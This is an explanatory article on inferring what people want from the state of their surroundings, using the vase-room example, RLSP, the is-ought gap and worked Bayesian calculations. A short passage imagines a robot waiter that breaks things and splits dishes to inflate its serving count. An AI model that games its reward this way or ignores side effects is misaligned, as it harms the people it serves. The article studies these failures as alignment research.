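# Learning what people want from the state of the world: inference from human effort, and its limits

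## The problem: an agent that foresees every effect but does not know which ones matter

Inferring preferences from the state of the world is a method in artificial intelligence (AI) research for working out what people want by examining the surroundings they have shaped. It is a form of reward learning, which tries to learn an agent's objective from evidence about people so that a programmer does not have to write the whole objective down. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a household robot or a software assistant. Most reward learning relies on things people do or say for the agent's benefit, such as demonstrating a task or choosing between two options. This method uses the state of the room, home or larger environment when the agent starts to act.

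*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example of a room with a vase in it. Alice asks her household robot to go to the purple door, and the vase stands on the shortest path. An objective that encodes her request literally rewards the robot only for being at the purple door, so the robot goes straight over the vase and breaks it.

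In this toy setting, the robot has a complete model of what each of its actions will do. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) stress in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post about the same work, that the robot's plan includes the vase breaking. But the robot has no reason to rank a future with an intact vase above one with a broken vase, and better cameras or a better physics model would not give it one.

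The vase example appeared earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water on the way. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect. A side effect is a change that the agent causes and that its task did not call for. More generally, the paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. An agent with such an objective may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task, such as knocking over the vase to save one step.

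### Why people leave so much out

Alice could have added "and don't break the vase". Shah and Krasheninnikov say people forget to state such preferences because they are used to having them satisfied and because there are so many.

The first reason is that a request for a chore names a change someone wants in the house. The vase is already intact, so Alice has no reason to mention it. People also tend to leave out what everyone can be expected to know. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) explains some of what people omit from picture captions by the maxim of quantity, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who captions a photograph of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. Captions are not requests, so this supports Alice's case only indirectly, but people seem to leave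 things out of both for the same reason.

The second reason is easier to feel with a busier room. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, with points worth more the sooner they come, so that the waiter has a reason to be quick. They invite the reader to work out what could go wrong, and offer a list of their own that they call incomplete:

- The waiter may track dirt and oil onto spotless furniture even though it could clean itself first, because cleaning takes time and earns nothing.
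- In its hurry it may knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or slide plates across to people and upset their glasses.
- If the electricity fails, it may go on trying to serve dishes when it ought to help, or at least keep out of the way.
- It may serve empty or incomplete dishes, or dishes that no one at the table wants, or split one dish into several small ones to raise the count.

A waiter that worked flawlessly in every restaurant would still have these incentives. Adding a penalty for damaging a particular item works for that item, but Amodei and colleagues point out that this approach does not scale. Besides breaking the vase, the robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to identify every possible disruption in advance.

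Many agents now take instructions in English, and the common sense their language models have absorbed fills some of the gaps in those instructions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of the instructions, and measured how often three models of the time met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather, the share was 22.9%. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because the models' accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

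Newer models still have this problem. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unspoken conditions. One example is a request to delete old documents to free up space, which no sensible listener would apply to active projects or to files without a backup. The best model met all the conditions in 48.3% of the scenarios. This result overstates how often everyday requests go wrong, because the test kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

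*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer match to the robot that reaches the door but breaks the vase. It gave agents 48 computer tasks in several versions, some with full instructions and some with one kind of information blurred or removed. When the missing information was a constraint, such as which files the agent must not open, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The scoring counted constraints that the instructions no longer mentioned, so the drop reflects the effect of leaving them out more than carelessness by the agents.

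### What stays the same, and what ought to

The frame problem is a similar, older puzzle in AI. It arose in 1969, when researchers tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules alone imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

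The direct remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving an object does not affect its colour. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M times N of these axioms, or nearly 50,000 for 50 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians wanted to replace them with one general default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that the action changed it. Making that default precise took years, but the technical problem is now more or less solved. Philosophers still argue about the wider problem of how a mind could pick out the facts that are relevant to what it is doing.

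Shah and colleagues apply the idea to objectives rather than facts. When designers specify a task, they usually say what the agent should do but forget to say what it should not do, which the paper calls the frame properties. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) makes the same comparison, because one action can have many effects and it is impractical to write a penalty for each bad one.

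The comparison is only partial, though, because the logician's problem was to work out what will happen, and Alice's robot can do that without difficulty. Logicians could also sensibly assume inertia, meaning that whatever they left unmentioned stays the same. The default for an objective is much less safe, because whatever the designer leaves unmentioned counts for nothing and the agent may change it at will.

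### The vase room in mathematical terms

Researchers model the room as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that makes a sequence of choices. A state, $s$, is a complete description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action, $a$, is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving to the next square or staying put. The dynamics give the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. In Alice's room, stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase with probability 1, and no action mends it.

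A feature is a measured aspect of a state. For this room Shah and colleagues chose the number of broken vases, whether the robot is standing on a carpet, and whether it is at each of the doors. A reward function scores states, here by a weighted sum of their features:

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Each $f$ is the value of one feature, and each $\theta$ (theta) is that feature's weight. A positive weight means the feature is worth having, and a negative weight means it is something to avoid. The specified reward is the reward function the human explicitly gives the agent. Alice's specified reward gives a weight of 1 to being at the purple door and 0 to everything else, because she mentioned nothing else.

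A zero weight on broken vases can make the robot choose the wrong path, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the robot has ten steps and earns a point for each step that ends at the door. The path over the vase reaches the door on step four and earns 7 points, while a detour reaches it on step six and earns 5, so the robot takes the direct path. Now suppose that Alice's real weight on broken vases is −1 and that the vase breaks on step two. The vase stays broken, so the direct path loses a point on each of the nine steps from then on and is worth 7 − 9 = −2, while the detour is still worth 5. Including Alice's real weight makes the detour the better path, even though the robot's predictions about the room are the same in both cases.

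A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Alice has a policy too, and researchers model her as following a reward function of her own, which the robot cannot see. They do not assume that she always picks the best option. The usual assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

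$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } c)$$

where $c$ is one of the options open to her and $\beta$ (beta) is a number that describes how rational she is. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

Suppose Alice walks to the purple door herself, with the same two routes and points, and $\beta$ is 1. She takes the better route more reliably when the gap in points is larger. If she does not care about the vase, the direct path is better by 2 points and she takes it about 88% of the time. If she does care, the detour is better by 7 points and she takes it more than 99.9% of the time.

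Someone who watches Alice can reason backwards from her behaviour to her reward function. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour. A person who cares about the vase would take the detour more than 99.9% of the time and an indifferent person about 12% of the time, so seeing Alice take it favours the hypothesis that she cares by roughly eight to one. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. If the detour crosses a carpet, for example, a fondness for carpets would explain Alice's route just as well.

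### The room as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning requires watching someone act, but a new robot has seen only the room, not Alice walking through it. Shah and colleagues propose that the room is already evidence of what Alice wants, because she was acting on her wishes long before the robot arrived. She has crossed the floor many times, and a breakable vase in the middle of it is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, it would be in pieces by now, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. Jeon and colleagues make the same observation about shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have arranged. Shah argues in a later dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that the state of an environment is particularly good at revealing what an agent should leave alone, which people tend to forget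 to specify. Alice forgot to mention the vase because it was already as she wanted it, which is also why the robot can learn her preference by looking at it.

Amodei and colleagues came close to this idea in 2016, when they remarked that side effects are probably bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. They took this as a reason for caution, and in 2019 Shah and colleagues used it as a source of information. Call the condition of the world when the robot starts to act the observed state, $s_0$, and suppose that Alice had been acting for $T$ steps before that, beginning from some earlier start state. $T$ is the horizon. The inferred reward is the reward function Alice was probably following, given $s_0$, and Shah and colleagues built an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), to compute it. Anyone using the idea first has to state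 the bridge assumption, the premise that lets them conclude what the robot ought to do from how the room is. Philosophers call the divide between those two kinds of claim the is-ought gap. They then have to separate the effects of Alice's effort from what would have happened anyway, compute the inferred reward, check that the room does reflect her wishes, and decide how much weight to give the result against what she asked for.

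## State the assumption that leads from facts to what the agent should do

The is-ought gap takes its modern form from a paragraph by the philosopher David Hume in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without mentioning the change. He wanted them to explain how an "ought" could follow from relations "entirely different from it". On the usual reading, his point is that factual premises alone cannot yield an "ought". Scholars still disagree about whether he meant to forbid the step or only to ask for a justification.

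Alice's room gives the robot only facts about the vase, the door and how long Alice has lived there. More facts like these would describe the room more fully, but none of them would be an instruction.

Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains the gap between is and ought as a general property of logic. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain substantive content that was missing from its premises, so nobody can deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention them. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, discuss one of the apparent exceptions, which the logician Arthur Prior published in 1960. From the fact that the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they do so or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference would still be valid with any other clause in place of the one about New Zealanders, so it gives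 no guidance.

Pigden separates what follows by logic alone from what follows only with a bridge principle, an extra premise that links two sets of terms. "Fritz is a bachelor" does not logically imply "Fritz has no wife" until someone adds the premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Alice's robot also needs a bridge principle to get from the condition of a room to what a robot should do, but no definition provides it.

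### The vase inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the reasoning about the vase looks like this:

1. Alice has been walking about the room for some time, and the vase is still intact.
2. The shortest routes cross the vase's square, and stepping there breaks the vase, so it would be in pieces by now unless Alice had kept going round it.
3. People act, imperfectly, to bring about what they want.
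4. So Alice probably wants the vase intact.
5. The robot should serve Alice's wants.
6. The direct path to the purple door breaks the vase, and a detour does not.
7. So the robot should take the detour, unless something that Alice wants more counts against it.

Statements 1, 2 and 6 describe the room, and the robot can get them from its cameras and its model of the dynamics. The bridge assumption consists of a psychological premise (statement 3), which connects the state of the room to what Alice wants, and a normative premise (statement 5), which connects what she wants to what the robot should do.

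The inference needs the psychological premise that Alice's wants influence her movements. If they did not, β would be 0 in the Boltzmann-rational model, and she would take each route half the time whether or not she cared about the vase. Her detour, which favoured the hypothesis that she cares by about eight to one at β = 1, would then favour neither hypothesis. An intact vase would be equally uninformative, because her wishes would not have affected whether it survived.

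The psychological premise also determines which hypothesis the evidence supports. If β is −1, Alice chooses worse options more often. If she cares about the vase, the detour is better by 7 points, and she takes it less than 0.1% of the time. If she is indifferent, the detour is worse by 2 points, and she takes it about 88% of the time. Seeing her take the detour therefore favours indifference by nearly a thousand to one. Hardly anyone believes that people behave this way, but their behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

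If we keep the psychological premise but drop the normative one, the argument still reaches statement 4, so the robot knows that Alice wants the vase intact. But no premise connects this knowledge to what the robot should do. Other premises in place of the normative one would lead to other conclusions. A burglar could conclude from Alice's care that the vase is probably worth stealing, and someone with a grudge against her could conclude that it is the thing to break.

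*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) makes this point in a footnote, using a different object. The main text describes a visitor who walks into a room, sees an elaborate house of cards and immediately becomes careful not to knock it down. The visitor has probably never seen one before, but can tell that someone put a lot of effort into it. The footnote adds that some visitors might want to knock it down, but even they would know that this counts as destruction, not a random side effect that nobody cares about. Both kinds of visitor draw the same conclusion from the cards, but that conclusion doesn't determine what they want to do.

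The "should" in statement 7 is therefore conditional. If the robot should serve Alice's wants, it should take the detour.

### A "should" that follows from an aim

The philosopher Max Black thought that some conclusions about what someone should do need no normative premise. *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (Jedynak, 1967), a Polish survey of the journal's articles on ethics, summarises Black's 1964 argument, which uses a chess example. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik, and the only way to do it is to move the queen. Therefore Fischer should move the queen. Both premises are factual, since one is about what a player wants and the other is about the position on the board. Black held that they give compelling reasons for the conclusion. Anyone who accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion would presumably be joking or using the words in some other sense.

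M. F. Cohen replied in 1965 that the conclusion is advice, and that advice cannot follow from true premises as the conclusion of a valid argument does, because it is neither true nor false. Black accepted that a smaller gap remains in practice. Someone who knows both premises may decline to give Fischer the advice without being irrational. A spectator who wants Botvinnik to win, for example, has good reason to keep quiet.

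Another criticism is that Black argued against the wrong thesis. According to *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, Black took Hume to hold that only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact, but people usually attribute a narrower thesis to Hume, that no *ethical* statement follows from statements of fact. The chess example challenges only the broad version, because moving the queen to checkmate Botvinnik is good strategy, not a moral duty.

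Black's pattern fits Alice quite well. She wants the vase intact and walking over it would break it, so she should walk round it. The robot's case is different because Alice is the one who wants the vase intact, while the "should" applies to the robot. If its designers have given the robot the aim of serving her, a chess-like "should" follows from that aim and the facts about the room. But whether they ought to have given it that aim is a moral question that Black's argument does not settle.

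Pigden raises a similar objection to John Searle, who also published an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" in 1964. Searle argued that promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation, so the fact that Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars entails that Jones ought to pay. Pigden replies that it entails only that, under the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay, just as, under the rules of chess, a player in check ought to respond to it.

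Pigden uses duelling, a practice that has died out, to show how little such an "ought" may amount to. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of deliberate deception and declined to apologise, so Wellington challenged him to a duel. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have fought or apologised. Many people at the time thought duelling barbaric, and they could understand its rules perfectly well and still deny that he had any duty to do either. Deriving a real duty from the rules requires a further moral premise, that people ought to follow the rules of duelling.

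Like the rules of a game, the objective that designers write into a robot determines what the robot should do according to that objective. Whether this is also the right thing to do depends on whether the designers chose a good objective.

### Whether the need for an assumption is a weakness

Rohin Shah, who worked on both RLSP and its successor, thinks a method can be sound even if it depends on a premise that no fact can prove. In a podcast discussion with Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, and a later exchange with a listener, he argued that some assumption must always bridge the is-ought gap and that it may be entirely reasonable. He compared this to induction, which is reasoning from past cases to future ones. Nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without a further assumption, such as that the world is simple or that the future will resemble the past. Shah is happy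 to build an assumption like that into an AI system, and sees no reason for despair if a system also needs one about what it should do.

Magnus and Mandle develop the same comparison in more detail. Scientists who melt one sample of bismuth infer the melting point of all bismuth, but they would not do this with wax, because bismuth is an element and wax is a mixture that varies from piece to piece. They can state this reason as an explicit premise, or they can leave it unstated and treat the step from one sample to all bismuth as a good inference. Both ways lead to the same conclusion and carry the same risk of error.

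Magnus and Mandle think moral reasoning also allows this choice. Suppose Nate is about to step into an open pit without noticing. Most people would conclude at once that they ought to warn him. A philosopher can add the premise that people should warn anyone about to fall into a pit, or accept the step from the fact to the duty as it stands. On this view, whether there is an is-ought gap depends on how people choose to set out their reasoning, which is a practical choice. It is better to warn Nate without stopping to formulate the premise, but when people disagree, writing it down lets them examine it.

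Robot designers have the same choice. They can state that the robot should serve Alice's wants, or they can program it to maximise whatever reward it infers from her room without stating that normative premise. The second design relies on the premise just as much, but the premise is harder to find and question. This is a good reason to state it openly if the robot will work in many homes.

The comparison with induction has a limit. If a sample of bismuth melts at an unexpected temperature, the scientist learns that something was wrong. Alice can correct a robot that has misread her wishes, but her correction shows only that statement 4 was false. Nothing the robot observes could show that it was wrong to serve her wishes at all.

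The listener disagreed with Shah and Shlegeris about the psychological side. Researchers often model a person as a utility function, which scores every outcome, and a decision-making process that pursues high scores but makes some mistakes. Many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The listener accepted this but denied that choosing well among them amounts to deriving an "ought" from an "is", because there is no true utility function to find. People describe one another as having goals because doing so is simple and gives good rough predictions. An AI system could apply the same standard and become as good as people at working out what someone wants. However, the listener was slightly pessimistic about extending these everyday judgments to a function that scores entire histories of the universe.

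Shah agreed with this and could not see a conflict. Shlegeris had already called modelling people with utility functions "a really sad state to be in", and Shah put the chance that treating people as maximisers of expected utility would turn out all right at roughly 10%. Shah's own algorithm models Alice as Boltzmann-rational, but his estimate was about alignment strategies that rest on such a model of people, and the vase argument needs a much weaker assumption. For statement 4 to be useful, "Alice wants the vase intact" only has to be the simplest good description of how she moves about one room.

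### Other ways across

Shlegeris suggested a different bridge. An AI system that is very good at factual questions could answer the factual question of what people would say if someone asked them what ought to happen, and then act on the answer. As Shah pointed out, this still requires an assumption, namely that whatever people say ought to be done is what ought to be done. Shah also offered the listener a more demanding version. Let $f(r)$ measure how good a reasoner $r$ is at moral reasoning, judged by human standards, and pick the best one:

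$$r^* = \arg\max_r f(r)$$

How well a reasoner meets human standards is a factual matter. The assumption that leads from such facts to what the agent should do is that $r^*$'s conclusions about what ought to be done are correct.

In the vase room, a robot using this approach would predict what Alice would say if asked whether it may break the vase. It could also predict her answers about things the room gives no evidence on. Lindner and Shah note that the room would look the same whatever Alice thought about carpets, so the robot cannot learn her views on carpets by looking, but it might guess what she would say about them. It could also use the room as evidence for its predictions, since a person who has walked round a vase for months will probably object if the robot breaks it.

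Pigden finds a similar bridge in Hume's own work. Hume defined a virtue as a quality that gives "the pleasing sentiment of approbation" to a spectator who takes a general point of view and has the facts right. This definition leads from facts about what people would approve of to what they ought to do, so on Pigden's reading Hume denied only that logic could make this step without a bridge principle. Pigden thinks the definition fails, because a well-informed spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. The same objection applies to predicting people's moral verdicts, since people can agree on a wrong answer. This is less of a problem for an engineer than for a philosopher looking for a definition, because an assumption that is usually true may be good enough to act on if someone watches for the exceptions.

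In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the observation that people learn about their own values. Someone may say, for instance, that they thought they wanted something but found it disappointing when they got it. Such learning requires evidence, and it is not obvious how any fact could be evidence about values. They propose that each person's brain makes this link by treating its own reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust, as evidence about what the person values.

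In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a person tries escamoles for the first time and likes the taste, which is evidence that escamoles are good. Then the person learns that escamoles are ant larvae and feels disgust, which is evidence against them. On reflection, the person attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion to eating insects and gives it less weight, much as a scientist would discount a reading from a faulty instrument. Wentworth and Lorell call values "fictional" in the sense that Harry Potter is. People can learn about Harry Potter and have beliefs about him, but only through a screen, and they learn about values only through reward signals.

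If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the psychological premise needs a small correction, because people act to bring about what they *believe* they want. Alice may have stepped round the vase for years out of loyalty to the aunt who gave it to her, and then feel relieved when it breaks. The state of the room would have reflected her mistaken belief about what she values. This correction doesn't affect the normative premise. Alice may learn what she values from her reward signals, but they give a robot no reason to help her get it. Some readers doubt that there is anything stable to learn about, because a person's desires may shift over a lifetime without approaching a settled set of values.

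### Whether an agent should serve preferences at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the normative premise that an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The paper describes this premise as part of a "preferentist" approach that dominates the field. The approach also holds that people's behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, that maximising expected utility is the standard of rationality, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

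Some of their objections concern the psychological premise. The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes, but people also depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as settling for an option that is good enough or judging the same choice differently depending on how it is worded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single score can represent what people care about. A weighted sum of features implies a rate of exchange between any two of them. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Alice lost one point for each step with a broken vase, as much as she gained from each step at the purple door. A person who owns an heirloom may have no such rate in mind. The paper describes people as constructing their preferences from their reasons and values, sometimes only when a choice forces them to.

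The objections to the normative premise would apply even if the robot could read Alice's preferences perfectly. Preferences change and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear which ones the robot should serve. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Suppose the robot arrives in an apartment building and finds a fire exit behind a neat stack of boxes. Somebody made the effort to stack them, so somebody evidently wants the exit blocked. The psychological premise applies just as it did for the vase, but a decent robot should not protect the boxes.

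Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the normative standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. For a system with a narrower job, it would be the criteria for that job.

A defender of the vase inference can accept most of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for learning rewards in narrow tasks and in contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against one another, and crossing a room without breaking anything is a very narrow task. The normative premise can also adopt their standard, changing from "the robot should serve Alice's wants" to "the robot should act as a good household helper would". A good helper takes care not to break what the householder has been looking after, so the robot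 still has to learn which things those are, and it can still do so from the room. Alice's preference is then evidence of what a good helper would do rather than the goal itself. The revised premise also gives the right result for the fire exit, because a good helper, on any reasonable account, would not keep it blocked.

The revised premise is harder to compute with. An algorithm can add an inferred weight for broken vases to a specified reward, but "a good household helper" is not a number, and someone has to decide what the role demands. The problem of how to trade one goal against another also remains. When the detour takes two extra steps, the robot hardly needs to know how much Alice values the vase. If the only other route to the purple door took an hour, the robot would have to weigh the vase against the delay. Alice may never have considered that question, and a good helper would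 probably ask her.

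## Ask what would have happened if nobody had cared

The vase argument depends on the claim that the vase would be broken by now if Alice had not kept walking around it. No such claim holds for other things in the room, such as any dust on the vase or faint track across the carpet, so the robot would be wrong to conclude that Alice wanted them.

An action counts as effort if it brings about or preserves a condition that would be unlikely if nobody cared about it. Effort in this sense need not be tiring. Stepping around a vase takes almost no energy, but it counts because a person who did not care about the vase would sooner or later have walked into it. Walking to the kitchen thousands of times takes far more energy, but the track this wears in the carpet is no sign that anyone wanted a track, because people with very different wishes would have worn the same one.

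Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the difference by counting reward functions, of which Alice could have had any of a vast number. Finding a vase intact in a busy room rules out most of them, because it would stay intact under only a few. Dust on the vase rules out very few, since it would gather under nearly all of them.

The robot has to work out what would have happened to the vase if someone had crossed the room as often as Alice does without giving it any thought. Comparing with an empty room wouldn't work, because the vase would survive there too.

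### Default, opportunity and cost

To apply the test, the robot can consider what would have happened by default, whether Alice had the opportunity to change it, and how much effort it took her to create or maintain the current state.

Young children take the default into account. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) analyse an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. Red discs made up all of the toys in the box for one group of children, half for a second and 18% for a third. The experimenter then laid out a disc and two other toys, asked which one the squirrel liked, and later repeated the procedure with new objects. Out of two chances, the children picked the squirrel's toy 0.96 times on average in the first group, 1.29 in the second and 1.67 in the third.

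A puppet grabbing toys at random would always get five discs from the first box. It would get five discs about once in 32 tries from a large box of the second kind, and about once in 5,300 from one of the third kind. The children attributed a preference to the puppet more readily when the result was less likely to happen by chance.

Even in the first group, the children picked the disc slightly more often than they would have by guessing among three toys. The difference may be noise, but Lucas and colleagues suggest another explanation. The squirrel could have taken nothing, which would make taking the discs a choice.

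Opportunity matters in studies of infants too. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* describes experiments in which infants watched an agent repeatedly approach the same object. If a second object had been present all along, the infants looked longer when the agent later switched to it, as though they had expected the agent to keep its preference. If the first object had been the only one there, they looked no longer at a later switch than at a repeat. Jeon and colleagues give an example in which people can reach a place either by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine. People must have kept off the carpet on purpose, since they could have walked on it. If a locked gate had closed it off, we could infer nothing about their wishes from its condition.

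The robot can therefore go wrong by misjudging what options a person had. In the main example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet beside it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, the typical mistake of this kind did not change what the robot went on to do, but the worst mistakes led it to believe the opposite of the truth. This can happen when all the person's options were poor and the robot thinks much better ones were available, because it then concludes that the person wanted the poor result.

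How much effort a choice takes affects how much it reveals about what someone wants. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants animations of a character approaching two others. To reach one of them, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. When both targets later stood on level ground, the infants looked longer if the character went to the one it had made less effort to reach (27.0 seconds on average, against 21.6 when it went to the other), which researchers read as surprise. Two of the three experiments replaced the barriers with ramps or gaps, and the result held. All three varied only physical effort, so they don't show whether infants treat risk or mental work the same way.

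Liu and colleagues model the character as maximising reward minus cost:

$$U = R - C$$

In this model, the effort someone puts into reaching a goal sets a lower limit on what the goal is worth to them, and the effort they refuse to make sets an upper limit. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to cross, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units and the second between 2 and 3. In the earlier example, the detour lost Alice 2 points, so if she reliably takes it, an intact vase must be worth more than 2 points to her.

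A choice that takes extra effort is also harder to explain by indifference. Alice's detour favoured the hypothesis that she cares by roughly eight to one because it was the longer route. If both routes were equally long, she would take that one half the time even if she didn't care, so seeing her take it would favour caring by only two to one.

### The vase, worked by hand

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a probability. Write $h$ for a hypothesis about what Alice wants and $s_0$ for the observed state. Then

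$$P(h \mid s_0) = \frac{P(s_0 \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(s_0 \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the robot looks at the room. $P(s_0 \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of finding the room in this condition if the hypothesis is true. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every hypothesis, so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

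Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses: Alice cares about keeping the vase intact, she is indifferent, or she wants it broken. The vase was whole when she moved in, and we'll use invented numbers for its daily chance of breaking: 1% if she cares, 10% if she is indifferent and 50% if she wants it broken. The chance isn't zero if she cares, because careful people have accidents, and it isn't 100% if she wants the vase broken, because people put things off.

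If she cares, the vase survives one day with probability 0.99 and 20 days with probability $0.99^{20}$, which is about 0.818. The same calculation for the other hypotheses gives:

| Hypothesis | Chance of breaking each day | Likelihood of an intact vase after 20 days | Probability of the hypothesis after 20 days | After 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cares | 1% | 0.818 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Alice is indifferent | 10% | 0.122 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
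| Alice wants it broken | 50% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | practically 0 |

The priors are equal, so they cancel. After 20 days, the probability that Alice cares is 0.818 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, or about 0.87.

The hypothesis that she wants the vase broken becomes very unlikely almost at once. Indifference becomes unlikely more slowly, because an indifferent person also leaves the vase standing on nine days out of ten. Each intact day multiplies the odds of caring over indifference by 0.99/0.90, which is 1.1. After 20 days the odds have been multiplied by 6.7, and after 40 days by 45.

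The result is accurate only if the answers to the questions about default and opportunity are accurate. If the vase is sturdy and an indifferent Alice would break it on only 2% of days, the probability that she cares is 0.55 after 20 intact days. If instead she was on holiday for 15 of the 20 days, only five days count as evidence and the probability is about 0.60. A robot that did not know about the holiday would put it at 0.87.

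### Dust, and a vase out of the way

The vase is also dusty. Here the hypotheses concern dust: Alice likes it, she is indifferent to it, or she would prefer a clean vase but not enough to wipe it. Dust settles in all three cases. If the chance of a visible layer after 20 days is 95% under each hypothesis, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and each hypothesis is exactly as probable as it was before. Waiting another 20 days makes no difference, and neither does the figure of 95%, since any likelihood that is the same for every hypothesis cancels. The robot can recognise this case only if it knows that dust settles by itself.

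A fourth hypothesis, that Alice wants a clean vase enough to wipe it every week, would become less probable, because it makes a thick layer of dust unlikely. But the dust doesn't help us choose among the other three. A spotless vase after 20 days would be informative, since someone must have cleaned it. Shah and Krasheninnikov reason the same way about a clean floor. If people hadn't cared about keeping it clean, they would have walked across it in dirty shoes at some point.

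A second vase stands in an alcove that Alice never needs to pass. If she wanted it broken, she could walk over and break it, so the likelihood of finding it intact after 20 days under that hypothesis is again about 0.000001. If she cares about it or is indifferent, she stays away, and the vase survives with probability almost 1. The robot can conclude that she does not want the vase broken, but caring and indifference each end up with a probability of 0.5. A 0.5 probability that she cares is too low to protect the vase from a robot whose shortest path runs through the alcove, and RLSP broke a faraway vase in one of its tests for this reason. If the alcove had been behind a door that Alice could not open, all three hypotheses would have kept their original probability of one third.

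### Apples in a basket

Effort can also reveal a goal. Suppose the robot finds a basket with two apples in it beside an apple tree. Shah and Krasheninnikov remark that the apples "didn't walk into the basket themselves", so Alice must have picked them and put them there. The robot may infer that she wants apples harvested.

The same kind of calculation works here. Suppose Alice adds at most one apple a day, and does so on 50% of days if she is keen on apples, 5% if she is mildly interested, and 0.1% if she does not care. If the basket was empty four days ago, the likelihood of finding exactly two apples in it is 0.375 for a keen Alice, 0.014 for a mildly interested one and 0.000006 for an indifferent one. With equal priors, the probability that she is keen is about 0.97.

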